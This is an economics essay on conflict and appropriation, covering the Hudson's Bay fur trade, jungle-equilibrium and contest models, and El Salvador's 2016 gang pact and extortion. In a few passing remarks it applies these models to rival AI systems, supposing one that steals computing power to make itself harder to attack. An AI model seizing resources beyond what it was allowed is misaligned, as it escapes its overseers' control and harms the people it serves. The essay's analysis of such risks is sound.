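Here $X$ is the number of beaver, $M$ is the most the land can support, $a$ is the fastest rate at which the population can grow, and $F(X)$ is the number added in a year before hunting. Hunters can take $F(X)$ beaver every year without changing the population. This sustainable catch is largest when $X = M/2$, which ecologists call the level of maximum sustained yield.

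The beaver population was roughly at that level until the 1730s, then fell to about half that level, or a quarter of what the land could support. Putting $X = M/4$ into the formula gives a sustainable annual catch of $3aM/16$, compared with a maximum of $aM/4$. Overhunting had therefore reduced the sustainable catch by a quarter.

The company's records show a larger fall. York Factory received about 35,000 beaver skins a year in the 1720s, 18,000 in the 1750s and 15,500 in the 1760s. Fort Albany took in nearly 23,000 a year in 1748 and 1749, but fewer than 6,000 in 1756 and 3,600 in 1770. Some of the missing furs went to French traders and their successors from Montreal, so the decline at the posts overstates the decline in beaver.

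It also reduced what Native traders could earn from beaver at York Factory. Even at the peak index of 115, 15,500 skins bought about 27 percent fewer goods than 35,000 skins had bought at 70. Sales of other furs, and of beaver to the company's competitors, made up some of the difference. But later hunters were left with fewer animals, and they had no say in the bargain between earlier hunters and the rival traders.

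Higher prices need not have caused overhunting. Hunters could have taken fewer animals and still earned more, but someone who spared a beaver could not be sure of finding it the next year. This uncertainty is greatest under open access, where anyone may hunt anywhere. The communities around Hudson Bay had some rules against this. Outsiders could not take furs for trade on another group's territory, but they could hunt there for food, including beaver. Visitors could also expect food and shelter from their hosts.

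These rules protected people from starvation in a place where hunts often failed. They also kept families from reserving beaver for later, which gave them less reason to conserve the animals. When the price rose, each hunter had more to gain from killing a beaver now, and he still could not count on keeping one he left alive.

Competition created the same problem for the traders. A sole buyer that keeps prices low, so that hunters kill fewer animals, can expect to buy the survivors' offspring later. With a French post nearby, the company's rival might have bought those furs instead. In simulations reported in *Indians, the Beaver, and the Bay*, Carlos and Lewis (1993) find that beaver numbers declined around all three posts, but that hunters overharvested only around the two with French competition. At Churchill, the third post, prices were more stable and there was no sign of overhunting.

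Binnema criticizes some assumptions behind these estimates, such as the claim that beaver have no important predators besides humans, so the size of the decline is uncertain. But he thinks the conclusion that hunters depleted the beaver agrees with other research.

### From passive rivalry to killing

Britain took over New France in 1763, and merchants based in Montreal replaced the French traders. The rivals were now all British subjects, under the same state for the first time, but the worst violence came later.

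Several Montreal firms formed the North West Company in 1779. According to The Canadian Encyclopedia's *The North West Company, 1779–1821*, it controlled nearly 80 percent of the northern fur trade by 1795. In 1804 it absorbed its main Montreal competitor, which left the Hudson's Bay Company as its chief rival. Carlos (1981), in *The Causes and Origins of the North American Fur Trade Rivalry*, argues that the two companies competed passively at first. The Hudson's Bay Company began competing much more aggressively after the Napoleonic Wars reduced demand for furs and caused it a financial crisis in 1809–10.

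In 1812 the Hudson's Bay Company and one of its shareholders, Lord Selkirk, settled Scottish farmers at Red River, near present-day Winnipeg. The rival North West Company depended on people there for pemmican, a food made from dried buffalo meat, to feed its northern posts. The colony's governor, Miles Macdonell, banned pemmican exports. Furs were scattered across the continent, but the food and canoe routes needed to collect them were concentrated in far fewer places. One company could cripple the other by seizing that food and those routes, without attacking the hunters.

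The law offered little protection. A British act of 1803 sent crimes committed in the fur territories to Canadian courts, but it did not explicitly say whether it covered the land in the Hudson's Bay Company's charter. Those courts were also far away. Red River is about 1,800 kilometers from Montreal in a straight line, and farther by canoe. The North West Company needed two sets of crews that met at Lake Superior to move goods between Montreal and the Northwest in a single season.

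Each side used whatever legal powers it could get. Norman McLeod, a partner in the North West Company, held a Canadian commission as a justice of the peace. After Macdonell restricted pemmican exports, McLeod ordered the arrest of Macdonell and the colony's sheriff for burglary and robbery. North West Company men took the sheriff to prison in Montreal. Macdonell refused to recognize the warrant, but then surrendered, hoping the settlers would be left in peace.

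The Hudson's Bay Company responded in May 1815 by creating its own hierarchy of governors and sheriffs, to be drawn from its employees. It also asked the Colonial Office in London for help, but the colonial secretary, Lord Bathurst, insisted that authorities in Canada should deal with the violence. As in Banda, the enforcers were parties to the dispute, but here there were two of them, and both claimed to represent the Crown.

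The companies also failed to solve the problem by negotiating. Their letters, which Carlos and Hoffman (1986) study in *The North American Fur Trade*, show repeated attempts to agree on how to divide the trade. During talks in 1815, the Hudson's Bay Company offered to leave the rich Athabasca region to its rival, even though it had already sent traders there. After the talks failed that December, both sides used hired bullies and kidnapping. They also went after furs that hunters owed to the other company, which made it riskier to give hunters credit.

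At Seven Oaks in June 1816, Métis hunters (people of mixed Indigenous and European descent) working for the North West Company killed 21 people from the colony, including its new governor, Robert Semple. OpenTextBC's *The New HBC and the New Nation to 1860* reports that courts acquitted everyone charged with murdering Semple, and that an independent investigation found his side had fired first. Selkirk retaliated by capturing Fort William, the Lake Superior post where the North West Company's crews exchanged furs for trade goods. The company lost two years' trade as a result.

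Most of this violence was between rival buyers and their allies. Native traders could still play the companies off against each other, as they had with the English and French. But each company could also gain by removing its rival. In 1821 they agreed to merge under the Hudson's Bay Company's name, after pressure from a British government tired of the conflict. The government stopped the fighting by supporting a monopoly, whereas an antitrust authority would have tried to keep two buyers in the market.

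Carlos and Hoffman describe the merger as the arrangement that maximized the companies' joint profit. The companies took so long to agree to it that hunting had already destroyed much of the potential gain. Each lacked information about the other and had committed to positions that were hard to abandon. Uncertainty about their legal rights also made agreement harder, so a clear court ruling might have brought a merger sooner. An earlier merger would have given Native traders fewer years with two buyers, but it might also have left more beaver.

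### The merged company as the only buyer

The new company was a monopsony, the only buyer in its market, until serious competition returned from the south in the late 1840s. Carlos and Lewis's price series ends in 1770, so it cannot show how much hunters lost from the merger. The best evidence, from Churchill, suggests that a sole buyer would pass on to hunters little of any rise in European prices. A fall in fur prices after 1821 would also be hard to attribute to the merger alone, because European demand was changing as silk replaced beaver in fashionable men's hats during the nineteenth century.

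Hunters had fewer alternatives in other ways. The merged company dismantled posts it no longer needed, which probably left some families with a longer journey. It paid hunters in credit they could spend only at the post where they had sold their furs. eCampusOntario's *Economies prior to the late 20th Century* points out that cash would have let them look for better prices elsewhere. The company did not pay cash until the late nineteenth century, when the railroad was bringing other traders closer.

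The effect on alcohol was more favorable, at least where the monopoly held. York Factory traded 458 gallons in 1740, which Carlos and Lewis calculate was barely enough for five small drinks per person that year in the area it served. Consumption per person perhaps doubled at its peak, when the French were also selling alcohol. After 1821, the liquor trade faced new limits, which American whisky traders near the border soon exploited. They and Métis traders drew furs away from the company.

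The company also had more reason to conserve beaver once it was the only buyer, much as an armed group that expects to stay has reason to spare the people it taxes. But Feit (2007) examines an attempt to restock beaver in the mid-nineteenth century and finds that the company's leaders initially misunderstood the animal's ecology. Northern Algonquian hunters had a part in what the leaders later learned. Feit disputes the idea that Native people learned conservation mainly from fur traders.

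The monopoly eventually broke down in 1849, when the company prosecuted Guillaume Sayer, a Métis trader, for selling furs to Americans. A large armed crowd gathered outside the courthouse at Red River. The jury found Sayer guilty, but the judge, intimidated by the crowd, imposed no sentence. Even with a court nearby and a verdict in its favor, the company could not stop its suppliers from selling to others.

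## A model economy in which the strong take from the weak

The nutmeg and fur trades mixed force with geography, distance and law, so neither shows the effect of force alone on an economy. Piccione and Rubinstein's *Equilibrium in the Jungle* (2007) isolates that effect with a model in which people are ranked by strength and anyone can take whatever a weaker person holds. Under the model's assumptions, the outcome is efficient, meaning that no one can be made better off without making someone else worse off, even if the weakest people end up with nothing. But taking uses up no resources in this model. In models where rivals must spend resources to become strong, each new rival adds to the resources wasted.

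### Strength in place of ownership

The textbook model of exchange starts with some people, their preferences, and a list of who owns what. Piccione and Rubinstein keep the people, preferences and total stock of goods, but replace the list of owners with a ranking from strongest to weakest. Everyone knows the ranking, so a weaker person gives things up to a stronger one without a fight.

In the model, each person can consume only a limited amount. Without this limit, the strongest would take everything. Piccione and Rubinstein defend it by arguing that people can physically consume only so much, though they accept that the desire for wealth may be unlimited. The limit makes the model a poor fit for takers who resell. The Dutch East India Company, for example, wanted the whole nutmeg harvest for sale in Europe, not for its own consumption.

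A jungle equilibrium is an allocation in which nobody wants anything that a weaker agent holds or that lies unclaimed. In an invented example, there are three people and three houses, and each person can live in only one house. Ana is stronger than Ben, and Ben is stronger than Cal.

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana (strongest) | River | Hill | Marsh |
| Ben | River | Hill | Marsh |
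| Cal (weakest) | Hill | River | Marsh |

They reach an equilibrium if they choose houses in order of strength. Ana takes the river house, Ben the hill house, and Cal the marsh house. Nobody can gain by force, because any house a person would prefer belongs to someone stronger. The same procedure works for any number of people and houses, so an equilibrium always exists. If nobody is indifferent between two houses, there is only one equilibrium.

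People can also reach this outcome without lining up to choose. *No Prices No Games!* (Richter and Rubinstein, 2024) describes a process in which everyone starts homeless. In each round, every homeless person goes to the best house that is empty or held by someone weaker, and the strongest arrival gets it. Ana and Ben both go to the river house and Ana wins, while Cal moves into the hill house unopposed. In the next round, Ben evicts Cal from the hill house. Cal then settles in the marsh, and nobody moves again.

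Cal could do much better in a market. Suppose he starts with the river house, Ana owns the hill house, Ben owns the marsh house, and the law protects all three. Ana and Cal each want the other's house, so they swap. Ben has nothing either of them wants, so he stays in the marsh. Cal gets his first choice because he owned something Ana wanted, whereas in the jungle what he holds at the start makes no difference.

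### Efficient, with nothing for the weakest

An allocation is efficient if no change could make someone better off without making someone else worse off. Economists' first welfare theorem is that competitive markets produce efficient allocations under standard assumptions. Piccione and Rubinstein prove a version of it for the jungle.

The proof for houses is short. Suppose some rearrangement of an equilibrium allocation would help at least one person and hurt nobody. The strongest person who moves must get a house she likes better, since she is not indifferent between any two. The person now living in that house must also move, and so must be weaker than she is. But then she could already have taken the house, so the original allocation was not an equilibrium.

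Leaving Cal in the marsh is efficient because any better house for him would mean a worse one for Ana or Ben. The result is harsher when five people divide a pie and each wants 40 percent of it. The two strongest take 40 percent each, the third strongest takes the remaining 20 percent, and the two weakest get nothing. This is also efficient, since giving the two weakest any pie would mean taking it from someone who wants it.

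Even efficiency depends on conditions. If Ana did not care which of two houses she lived in, she might occupy the one that Ben badly wanted. For divisible goods, Piccione and Rubinstein also need preferences to be smooth in a technical sense. Their definition of equilibrium lets an agent rob only one weaker person at a time, and without smoothness some improvements would require robbing two at once.

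Another condition is that people care only about what they themselves have. Richter and Rubinstein give an example with three people and three houses in a circle. The two stronger people each want to live in the house immediately clockwise of the other's. The weakest person is always in a house that one of them wants, so the evictions never end. The Dutch company also cared about what others held, which is why it limited the supply of nutmeg. Nobody in the basic jungle would have a reason to limit supply.

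The second welfare theorem carries over less well. In a market, it states that, under suitable assumptions, a government can reach any efficient allocation by changing who owns what at the start and then letting people trade. In the jungle, a planner would instead choose the strength ranking. This works for houses, because every efficient allocation gives at least one person their first choice. The planner ranks that person strongest, sets their house aside, and repeats this with everyone else.

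When people can divide goods, there are generally some efficient allocations that no ranking of people by strength produces. If two people each want a whole pie, the stronger one gets all of it under either possible ranking. An equal split would also be efficient, but neither ranking produces it. With any number of people, there are finitely many rankings and usually infinitely many efficient allocations.

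In public lectures, Rubinstein presents the model as the first class at a "University of the Jungle", where students learn about coercion in the same terms that real students learn about markets. Without recommending the jungle, he argues that the case for either system depends on whether we approve of what people bring to it, which is wealth in a market and strength in the jungle. So a proof that rival AI systems would divide resources efficiently wouldn't show that people would get any.

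### What entry does when rivals pay to fight

Piccione and Rubinstein note that their model does not explain where strength comes from, assumes that using force takes no resources, and leaves out coalitions. When they add production later in the paper, efficiency becomes harder to guarantee. There may be several ways to make what the strongest person wants, and she has no reason to choose the one that leaves the most for everyone else.

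Costless force is plausible when everyone knows who would win. Rivals of similar strength have reason to spend money on getting stronger. Economists model this spending with a contest function, a formula that gives each rival's share of a prize from what each spends on fighting. Garfinkel and Skaperdas (2006), in *Economics of Conflict*, review several versions, of which the most common is

$$p_i = \frac{g_i^m}{g_1^m + g_2^m + \dots + g_n^m}$$

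Here $g_i$ is what rival $i$ spends, $p_i$ is its share of the prize, and $m$ measures how decisive spending is. If one of two rivals spends twice as much as the other, it gets two thirds of the prize when $m = 1$ and eight ninths when $m = 3$. The share can also stand for the chance of winning the whole prize, which is equivalent for rivals who are indifferent to risk. Garfinkel and Skaperdas knew of no attempt to estimate such a formula from data.

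To see what entry does, let $m = 1$, so that shares are proportional to spending. If the prize is worth $R$ and the other rivals spend $S$ between them, rival $i$ gains

$$\frac{g_i}{g_i + S}\,R - g_i$$

An extra dollar of spending raises the value of its share by $SR/(g_i+S)^2$, so it keeps spending until this equals one dollar. When all $n$ rivals are alike they spend the same amount $g$, which makes $S$ equal to $(n-1)g$. The condition becomes

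$$\frac{(n-1)R}{n^2 g} = 1, \qquad \text{so} \qquad g = \frac{R(n-1)}{n^2}$$

Multiplying by $n$ gives total spending of $R(n-1)/n$. For a prize of 100, the results are:

| Rivals | Each spends | Total spending | Each gains after spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25 | 50 | 25 |
| 3 | 22.2 | 66.7 | 11.1 |
| 4 | 18.75 | 75 | 6.25 |
| 10 | 9 | 90 | 1 |

As the number of rivals grows, each spends less, but their total spending rises. Two rivals together spend half the value of the prize and four spend three quarters, whereas a single claimant would spend almost nothing.

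New sellers also reduce profits in a market, but customers receive what the sellers lose. In the contest, a second rival's arrival destroys 50. Anyone who owned the prize beforehand loses all of it, whether there are two rivals or ten, unless a rival spends its money defending the owner, as the English did for a while on Pulo Run.

The waste depends on the assumptions. With $m = 1/2$, extra spending has less effect on the outcome, and two rivals together use up only a quarter of the prize. The formula also assumes a fixed prize, but in practice the prize can shrink as more rivals enter. Bueno de Mesquita's *Factional Conflict and Territorial Rents* models gangs that compete economically as well as fight, and finds that new territory becomes less profitable as the number of gangs grows.

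Rivals can avoid fighting and still waste resources on weapons. Garfinkel and Skaperdas consider rivals who expect to settle peacefully and each get a share of the prize equal to their chance of winning a war. In their basic model, these rivals buy as many weapons as they would for a war, because every weapon improves their bargaining position. The settlement saves only what fighting would have destroyed. Other rules for dividing the prize can also lead rivals to buy fewer weapons.

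Peace can also break down when rivals care a lot about the future. Under a settlement, both sides keep paying for weapons every year, while the winner of a war may have no opponent left to arm against. Patience also made taking more attractive in the earlier choice between buying and taking.

### When fighting takes effort away from making things

So far we have assumed that the prize already exists, but someone usually has to produce it. Economists call the choice between arming and producing "guns versus butter." In Garfinkel and Skaperdas's version, two agents each divide their resources between weapons and production. Everything they produce goes into a common pool, which the contest function then divides between them.

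If each agent has 100 units of resources, each unit makes one unit of output, and $m = 1$, both spend half of their resources on weapons. They produce 100 units together and get 50 each. With secure property they would have produced 200 and kept 100 each.

Now suppose that one agent is four times as productive as the other. The better producer gives up four units of output for every unit of resources it puts into weapons, while the worse producer gives up only one. The worse producer therefore arms more heavily and wins a larger share:

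| | Better producer | Worse producer |
|---|---|---|
| Resources | 100 | 100 |
| Spent on weapons | 42 | 83 |
| Output | 233 | 17 |
| Share of the pool | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Final income | 83 | 167 |
| Income with secure property | 400 | 100 |

The less productive agent gains from the absence of property rights, even though total output falls by half. This inverse relation between productivity and power is a central result of *Cooperation, Conflict And Power In The Absence Of Property Rights* (Skaperdas, 1992). The paper also shows that agents can avoid conflict without property rights, even if they meet only once. They may cooperate while one dominates the other.

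In a market, customers benefit when the best producer wins, and the example shows how the best producer can lose when rivals can take each other's output. But the example assumes that both agents are equally good at fighting. If one AI developer's systems were better than its rivals' at both research and hacking, the contest might not favor the weaker producer in this way.

People can also respond to theft by making things that are harder to steal. Garfinkel and Skaperdas add an inferior good, which they compare to margarine, that each agent can make alone and keep safely. In the equal case, joint production leaves each agent with 50 after arming. If working alone would yield 60, both agents give up joint production, though it would be worth 100 to each if property were secure. The loss here comes from forgone trade. Villagers inland from the Angolan coast similarly kept little in store,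 but credit let them go on trading.

Trade can encourage arming when the rivals are fighting over something they can sell. In another of the survey's models, two countries contest some land and can trade its services at world prices. Their spending on weapons rises in proportion to the land's market value. If the world price is moderately higher than the price at home, opening to trade makes both countries worse off, because they spend more on additional weapons than they gain from trading. If the world price is high enough, the gains from trade exceed the additional spending on weapons.

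Hirshleifer (1995), in *Anarchy and Its Breakdown*, examines how long such a situation can last. By anarchy he means a situation where no higher authority controls the rivals, so each can take resources by force and must guard its own. His examples include claim jumpers in the California gold rush, gangs in Prohibition-era Chicago, and male elephant seals. He argues that anarchy is a form of order, though a fragile one, and that it lasts only under two conditions.

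Anarchy depends on two conditions to last. The first is that returns to fighting diminish strongly, which means that $m$ in the contest function is low enough. When $m$ is high, a rival that spends modestly more wins most of the resources and can use them to build a larger lead later. The second is that everyone's income stays above the minimum needed to survive. New rivals make this harder. In the contest for a prize of 100, going from two rivals to four cuts each one's gain from 25 to 6.25. If either condition fails, anarchy may give way to a hierarchy or to a formless state that Hirshleifer calls "amorphy".

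Hirshleifer's conditions matter for the hope that several AI systems will hold each other in check. Even if there are several rivals at the start, there may not be several later. That depends partly on how much a small advantage in attack or defense affects the outcome of a conflict, which we can't learn by counting competing developers.

### Coalitions of rivals

Rivals could reduce the waste by fighting in groups. Garfinkel and Skaperdas study groups that compete for a prize, after which the members of the winning group fight each other over how to divide it. For four rivals and a prize of 100, their formulas give these results:

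| Arrangement | Total spending | Expected gain for each rival |
|---|---|---|
| Four separate rivals | 75 | 6.25 |
| Two pairs, whose members fight over the winnings | 62.5 | 9.4 |
| One group of four, whose members fight over the prize | 75 | 6.25 |
| One group of four, with a binding agreement to share equally | 0 | 25 |

Pairs waste less because their members put less into the fight. Each member bears the full loss of what he puts in, but has to share the prize with a partner. Putting all four in one group doesn't reduce the waste further unless they can divide the prize peacefully, because otherwise they have the same fight inside the group.

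These groups may not last. A member who leaves to fight alone no longer has to share, so he has reason to fight harder while the others continue to hold back. A pact among rivals therefore needs enforcement. The Dutch and English companies' partnership in the Spice Islands fell apart within four years, even though a treaty and two governments backed it.

A binding agreement would save the four rivals 75, none of which would go to the prize's original owner. In a market, an agreement among sellers not to compete takes money from customers. An agreement not to fight over someone else's property benefits the takers and may also spare bystanders harm from the fighting. Whether third parties should welcome a pact therefore depends on whether the rivals were competing to sell to them or to take from them.

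### Threats before voluntary exchange

Force and trade often go together, as when the Dutch signed treaties with villages they were blockading. *Equilibrium in the Jungle Edgeworth Box* (Houba and Luttens, 2025) models a stronger agent that first uses force on a weaker one and then bargains with it. Property rights protect some allocations from force.

The worked example has two goods, called grain and cloth here, with four units of each. Both agents want some of each good, but the weaker agent manages better than the stronger one with only one of them. The stronger agent can impose any division in which four times its grain plus three times its cloth is at most 16. Its welfare is its grain multiplied by its cloth.

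In the jungle equilibrium, where force alone decides who gets what, the stronger agent takes 2 units of grain and about 2.67 of cloth, for a welfare of 5.33. Both agents could still gain if the stronger one traded a little of its cloth for grain. If the weaker agent set the terms of that trade, the stronger one would end up with about 2.31 units of each good.

A stronger agent that can dictate the terms takes all 4 units of cloth and only 1 of grain, which temporarily lowers its welfare to 4. The weaker agent now has 3 units of grain and no cloth, so it is willing to give up 2.25 units of grain for 0.75 of cloth. The stronger agent ends with 3.25 units of each good and the weaker with 0.75.

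| | Stronger agent's grain and cloth | Weaker agent's grain and cloth |
|---|---|---|
| After force | 1 and 4 | 3 and 0 |
| After trade | 3.25 and 3.25 | 0.75 and 0.75 |

The final trade is voluntary and leads to an efficient allocation. Someone who saw only that trade could not tell that the stronger agent had seized the cloth to get a better price for it. When bargaining power is between the two extremes, the stronger agent chooses a threat between these two seizures. Houba and Luttens conclude that the jungle equilibrium is rarely the right starting point for predicting later trade, because a farsighted taker seizes what will help it bargain rather than what it most wants to consume.

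Redistribution also has limits in their model. A government may give the weaker agent a larger share, but if the new holdings can be seized, the stronger agent will use force to improve its own position. Owners gain from trade only to the extent that something protects their holdings before bargaining starts.

### When the strongest taker protects property

That protection can come from another agent that can take. *The Emergence of Enforcement* (Anderlini, Felli and Piccione, 2024) starts with two agents who have 100 units each and could each reach 110 by cooperating. To cooperate, they must give up the means to steal. The stronger agent prefers to keep them and takes 80 units from the weaker one, leaving it with 20.

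If there is a third agent who is stronger than both, the two original agents cooperate and make 110 each in the equilibrium that the paper describes. The third agent takes 40 from each of them, so each keeps 70.

The middle agent could still rob the bottom one, but it would end up worse off. The model assumes that an agent is easier to rob when it has already collected stolen goods. If the middle agent took 80 from the bottom one, the top agent would stop taking from both and take 120 from the middle agent alone. Even before subtracting the cost of the robbery, the middle agent would be left with 100 + 80 − 120 = 60, less than the 70 it gets by cooperating.

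The top agent unintentionally enforces property rights between the other two by going after the most attractive target. The bottom agent has 70 instead of 20, but the middle agent is worse off than when it was the strongest. Neither is protected from the top agent. Similarly, an armed group that settles in one place and taxes it may keep other thieves away.

Anderlini and colleagues prove that if there are enough agents, an equilibrium of this kind exists however those below the top agent are ranked. If many agents rank directly below the same stronger agent, there may also be equilibria in which hardly anyone cooperates and stealing is widespread.

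The result depends on the assumption that loot makes its holder a more attractive target. The paper acknowledges that an agent could instead spend stolen wealth on defense, which would have the opposite effect. An AI system that stole computing power, for example, might use it to make itself harder to attack. The proof also assumes that one agent is stronger than all the others, so it does not cover two evenly matched rivals at the top.

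## El Salvador's gang pact and the price of extortion

In March 2016, the two gangs that controlled much of El Salvador agreed to stop fighting each other. Killings fell by nearly half, and the gangs began charging businesses more to leave them unharmed. *Market Structure and Extortion* (Brown, Montero and colleagues, 2025) measures the increase using the records of a company that paid the gangs more than 50,000 times. The pact was collusion between takers, so it offers a rare chance to see what victims gain and lose when takers stop competing.

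Mara Salvatrucha (MS-13) and Barrio 18 together had 87 percent of El Salvador's gang members. Their main income was extortion, which is collecting payment by threatening harm. They fought over territory because a gang could collect only in areas it controlled. In 2015, the country had 103 murders per 100,000 people, the highest rate in the world.

The government negotiated a truce in 2012 and abandoned it the next year. In 2016, gang representatives negotiated with each other directly, with help from religious leaders. They agreed not to invade each other's territory or attack each other's members, and set up a 12-member committee to settle boundary disputes. "There's always someone that shoots, but that is why we are here," one representative said. The murder rate fell within three months and stayed near that lower level through 2019.

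### What the company paid

The company is a wholesale distributor of consumer goods and medicines whose trucks serve almost the whole country. Before delivering in gang territory, a driver would stop to meet a gang representative and phone the company's security team. The team confirmed the amount with the gang and recorded it, which made it harder for drivers to invent payments. From March 2012 to March 2019, the team recorded 51,576 payments of $0.50 to $140. Among trucks that made payments, the average was about $16 a day, roughly half the cost of the driver's labor.

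Such records are rare because few victims report extortion to the police. These records show that gangs charged more where they expected the victim to have more. They judged this by the shop receiving the delivery and its surroundings. This was only a rough guide, since a delivery worth 1 percent more was associated with a payment only 0.04 percent higher. Gangs rarely looked inside the trucks, and the value of the goods still on board made little difference to the payment.

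### Contested and single-gang municipalities

Brown and colleagues compare how extortion payments changed after March 2016 in municipalities where the gangs had been competing and in those where one gang dominated. The pact should have made little difference in the second group, where the dominant gang already had no rival, so the comparison helps separate the pact's effect from everything else that changed that year.

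They tell the two apart by looking at which gang committed the killings in the three years before the pact. If MS-13 committed a share $s_1$ and Barrio 18 a share $s_2$, the index of concentration is

$$H = s_1^2 + s_2^2$$

The index is 0.5 for an even split between two gangs, 0.82 for a split of 90 to 10, and 1 for a single gang. The quarter of municipalities with the highest values count as single-gang, and the rest as contested. After the pact, killings involving gangs dropped in the contested municipalities and barely changed in the others, so the index seems to identify where the pact mattered.

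Extortion payments followed similar trends in both groups before the pact. Afterward they rose by an average of 20 to 25 percent in the contested municipalities relative to the others, slowly at first and then clearly after about four months. The gangs did not collect noticeably more often, so the increase came from larger payments. In an earlier summary for ProMarket (2021), the researchers put the increase at 15 to 20 percent and noted that extortion stayed mostly unchanged in single-gang areas.

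The result holds up under several changes of method:

| Method | Estimated increase in extortion |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 22.5% |
| Comparing parts of the same delivery route | 23% |
| Using the home areas of jailed gang members instead of killings | 24–28% |
| Moving the line between contested and single-gang areas | 18–30% |
| Using smaller districts | 17–22% |

Richer customers do not seem to explain the increase, because household income and spending did not measurably change. Accounting for a police program that began around the same time barely changed the estimated increase. The increase was about 35 percent in the more developed half of municipalities and too small to distinguish from zero in the less developed half.

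The main estimate has a wide margin of error, though, from about 4 to 50 percent. All the checks use payments by the same company around the same event, so a problem with either would affect them all. For example, the government was debating tougher measures against the gangs when the gangs made the pact, and those measures may have affected the two groups of municipalities differently in ways that the police program does not capture. The company was also an unusual victim, with its own security team and long-standing contracts.

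### Why this was not undercutting

Sellers undercut each other because a lower price wins customers. But the distributor could not choose which gang to pay, because each gang had exclusive control of its territory and charged for deliveries there. Barrio 18 would not have gained any deliveries in MS-13 territory by halving its rate. To collect there, it had to take the streets by force.

The model in the paper gives a different reason why rivalry might keep extortion down, which is that fighting makes it more expensive to collect. In each municipality, two identical gangs choose how much violence to use against each other and how much to charge the distributor per unit sold. A gang that uses violence $h$ against a rival using $h'$ controls this share of the territory:

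$$s = \frac{1}{2} + \sqrt{h} - \sqrt{h'}$$

This is a contest function based on the difference between the rivals' efforts instead of their ratio.

The distributor is the only supplier of its good, and customers buy $\alpha - \beta p$ units at price $p$. Its other costs are set to zero for simplicity. If it must pay $e$ per unit in extortion, it earns most by charging $(\alpha + \beta e)/2\beta$ and selling $(\alpha - \beta e)/2$ units. A gang's profit is therefore

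$$s \cdot e \cdot \frac{\alpha - \beta e}{2} - \phi h e$$

The first part is what the gang collects in its territory. The second is its cost, which multiplies violence by the extortion rate, so more of either raises the cost of the other. Brown and colleagues justify this by noting that gangs have limited members and that war makes every other activity more dangerous.

Suppose $\alpha = 2.6$, $\beta = 15$ and $\phi = 1$. Under a pact, the gangs split the territory equally and use no violence against each other. Each then charges the rate that brings in the most money, which is $\alpha/2\beta = 2.6/30$, or about 0.087. At a higher rate, the gang would lose more from reduced sales than it gained from charging more per unit.

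When the gangs fight, each has to choose violence and extortion together. More violence is worth its cost until

$$\sqrt{h} = \frac{\alpha - \beta e}{4\phi}$$

and the most profitable extortion rate at that level of violence is

$$e = \frac{\alpha - 4\phi h}{2\beta}$$

Both conditions hold when $h$ is about 0.167 and $e$ is about 0.064. The full results are:

| | No gangs | Gangs at war | Gangs with a pact |
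|---|---|---|---|
| Violence by each gang | 0 | 0.167 | 0 |
| Extortion per unit | 0 | 0.064 | 0.087 |
| Distributor's price | 0.087 | 0.119 | 0.130 |
| Units sold | 1.30 | 0.82 | 0.65 |
| Each gang's profit | – | 0.016 | 0.028 |

The pact raises the extortion rate by 35 percent and the distributor's price by 9 percent. The gangs collect only 7 percent more in total, because the distributor sells less. About 85 percent of their extra profit comes from avoiding the cost of war. An ordinary cartel has no such saving, so it has to get its extra profit from customers.

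Leaving violence aside, customers in this example are better off when the gangs fight than when they make peace, but they are still much worse off than with no gangs at all. Rivalry between takers removes only part of the harm they do, and it does so by wasting the takers' resources.

### Does extortion pay for the war?

The model's prediction depends on how fighting and collecting affect each other's costs. If the cost of violence were $\phi h$ regardless of how much the gang charged, a larger territory would bring in more money but would not change the best rate to charge on each street. Gangs would charge 0.087 whether at war or at peace, so a pact would reduce violence without changing the extortion rate.

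There is some evidence that gangs put more effort into collecting once they stopped fighting. Arrests for gang-related threats rose in the contested municipalities, while arrests for other threats did not. More tentative evidence suggests that stops took longer, and that gangs raised their demands most at shops that received larger deliveries. None of this measures how much harder war had made collecting, but it fits the idea that the gangs moved people from fighting to collecting.

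A truce could instead reduce extortion. A gang that might soon lose a territory has little reason to keep its victims in business, so war could push it to take more now, even if that reduced its later income. A secure peace would remove that pressure. Peace should also reduce gangs' need for money if they extort people to pay for weapons and fighters, but that alone would not lead a profit-seeking gang to charge less, since it would want the most profitable rate whatever it spent the money on.

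Evidence from Mexico supports this possibility. *Living in Fear* (Magaloni, Robles and colleagues, 2020) reports on a nationwide survey about drug cartels from July 2011. The survey used list experiments, in which people say how many items on a list apply to them without revealing which ones. Cartels in sole control of a territory extorted less than cartels contesting one, and gave residents more help, such as loans or money for burials. The researchers argue that a cartel expecting to keep a territory wants residents to cooperate, for instance by reporting who enters it.

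The Mexican finding compares different places at one time, which can be misleading. In El Salvador, too, extortion was higher where the gangs competed, yet it rose when they stopped competing. Richer places attract rival gangs and have more to extort, so extortion can be high there even if competition reduces it. Differences in wealth could also explain part of the Mexican result, although that study accounts for some differences between territories.

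The two findings could also both be correct. Mexican cartels earned much of their money from drugs and needed quiet territory for that business, so extorting residents put their drug income at risk. Salvadoran gangs depended on extortion. A pact also gives less security than sole control, because either side can break it.

A second study of the same pact, *Gangs, Truce and their Effects on Firms* (Jaramillo Calderon and Keefer, 2023), poses a more direct challenge. It uses a survey that asked small businesses about crime in 2015, 2017 and 2019. Among firms with fewer than ten workers, it finds no significant change in how often gangs demanded money or how much they asked for. Firms that received a demand became about 6 percentage points less likely to pay. The chance of suffering property damage rose by about 10 percentage points.

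They suggest that the pact made the threat of murder less believable, so more owners refused to pay. Gangs that no longer feared their rivals were then freer to punish refusals by damaging property. Among firms with fewer than ten workers, those in places with more killings before the pact cut their staff by about 2 percent compared with similar firms elsewhere. Medium-sized firms cut theirs by about 8 percent. The average effect across firms of all sizes was not statistically significant, though yearly estimates show a decline from 2017.

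The two studies' results may differ because their victims did. A gang could probably get more from a national distributor than from a shop with four workers. The distributor also recorded payments as they happened, while shop owners had to remember them. Neither study finds that gangs asked for less after the pact, so there is little support for the idea that peace made extortion cheaper in El Salvador. But the distributor's 20 to 25 percent increase may not apply to small businesses.

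### From the truck to the pharmacy

The distributor passed most of its extra cost on to shops. Its margin, the difference between what it paid and charged for goods, rose by about 12 percent on the deliveries nearest to extortion payments. Brown and colleagues calculate that shops paid nearly $1 more for each extra dollar of extortion. The increase was smaller for shops farther away, and was not statistically significant for all shops within 5 kilometers taken together.

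The company kept serving the affected areas because it had contracts to fulfill and was often the only supplier. It raised its margins most on staple foods, which people keep buying when prices rise. Poorer households spend more of their income on such foods, so they probably bore more than their share of the cost.

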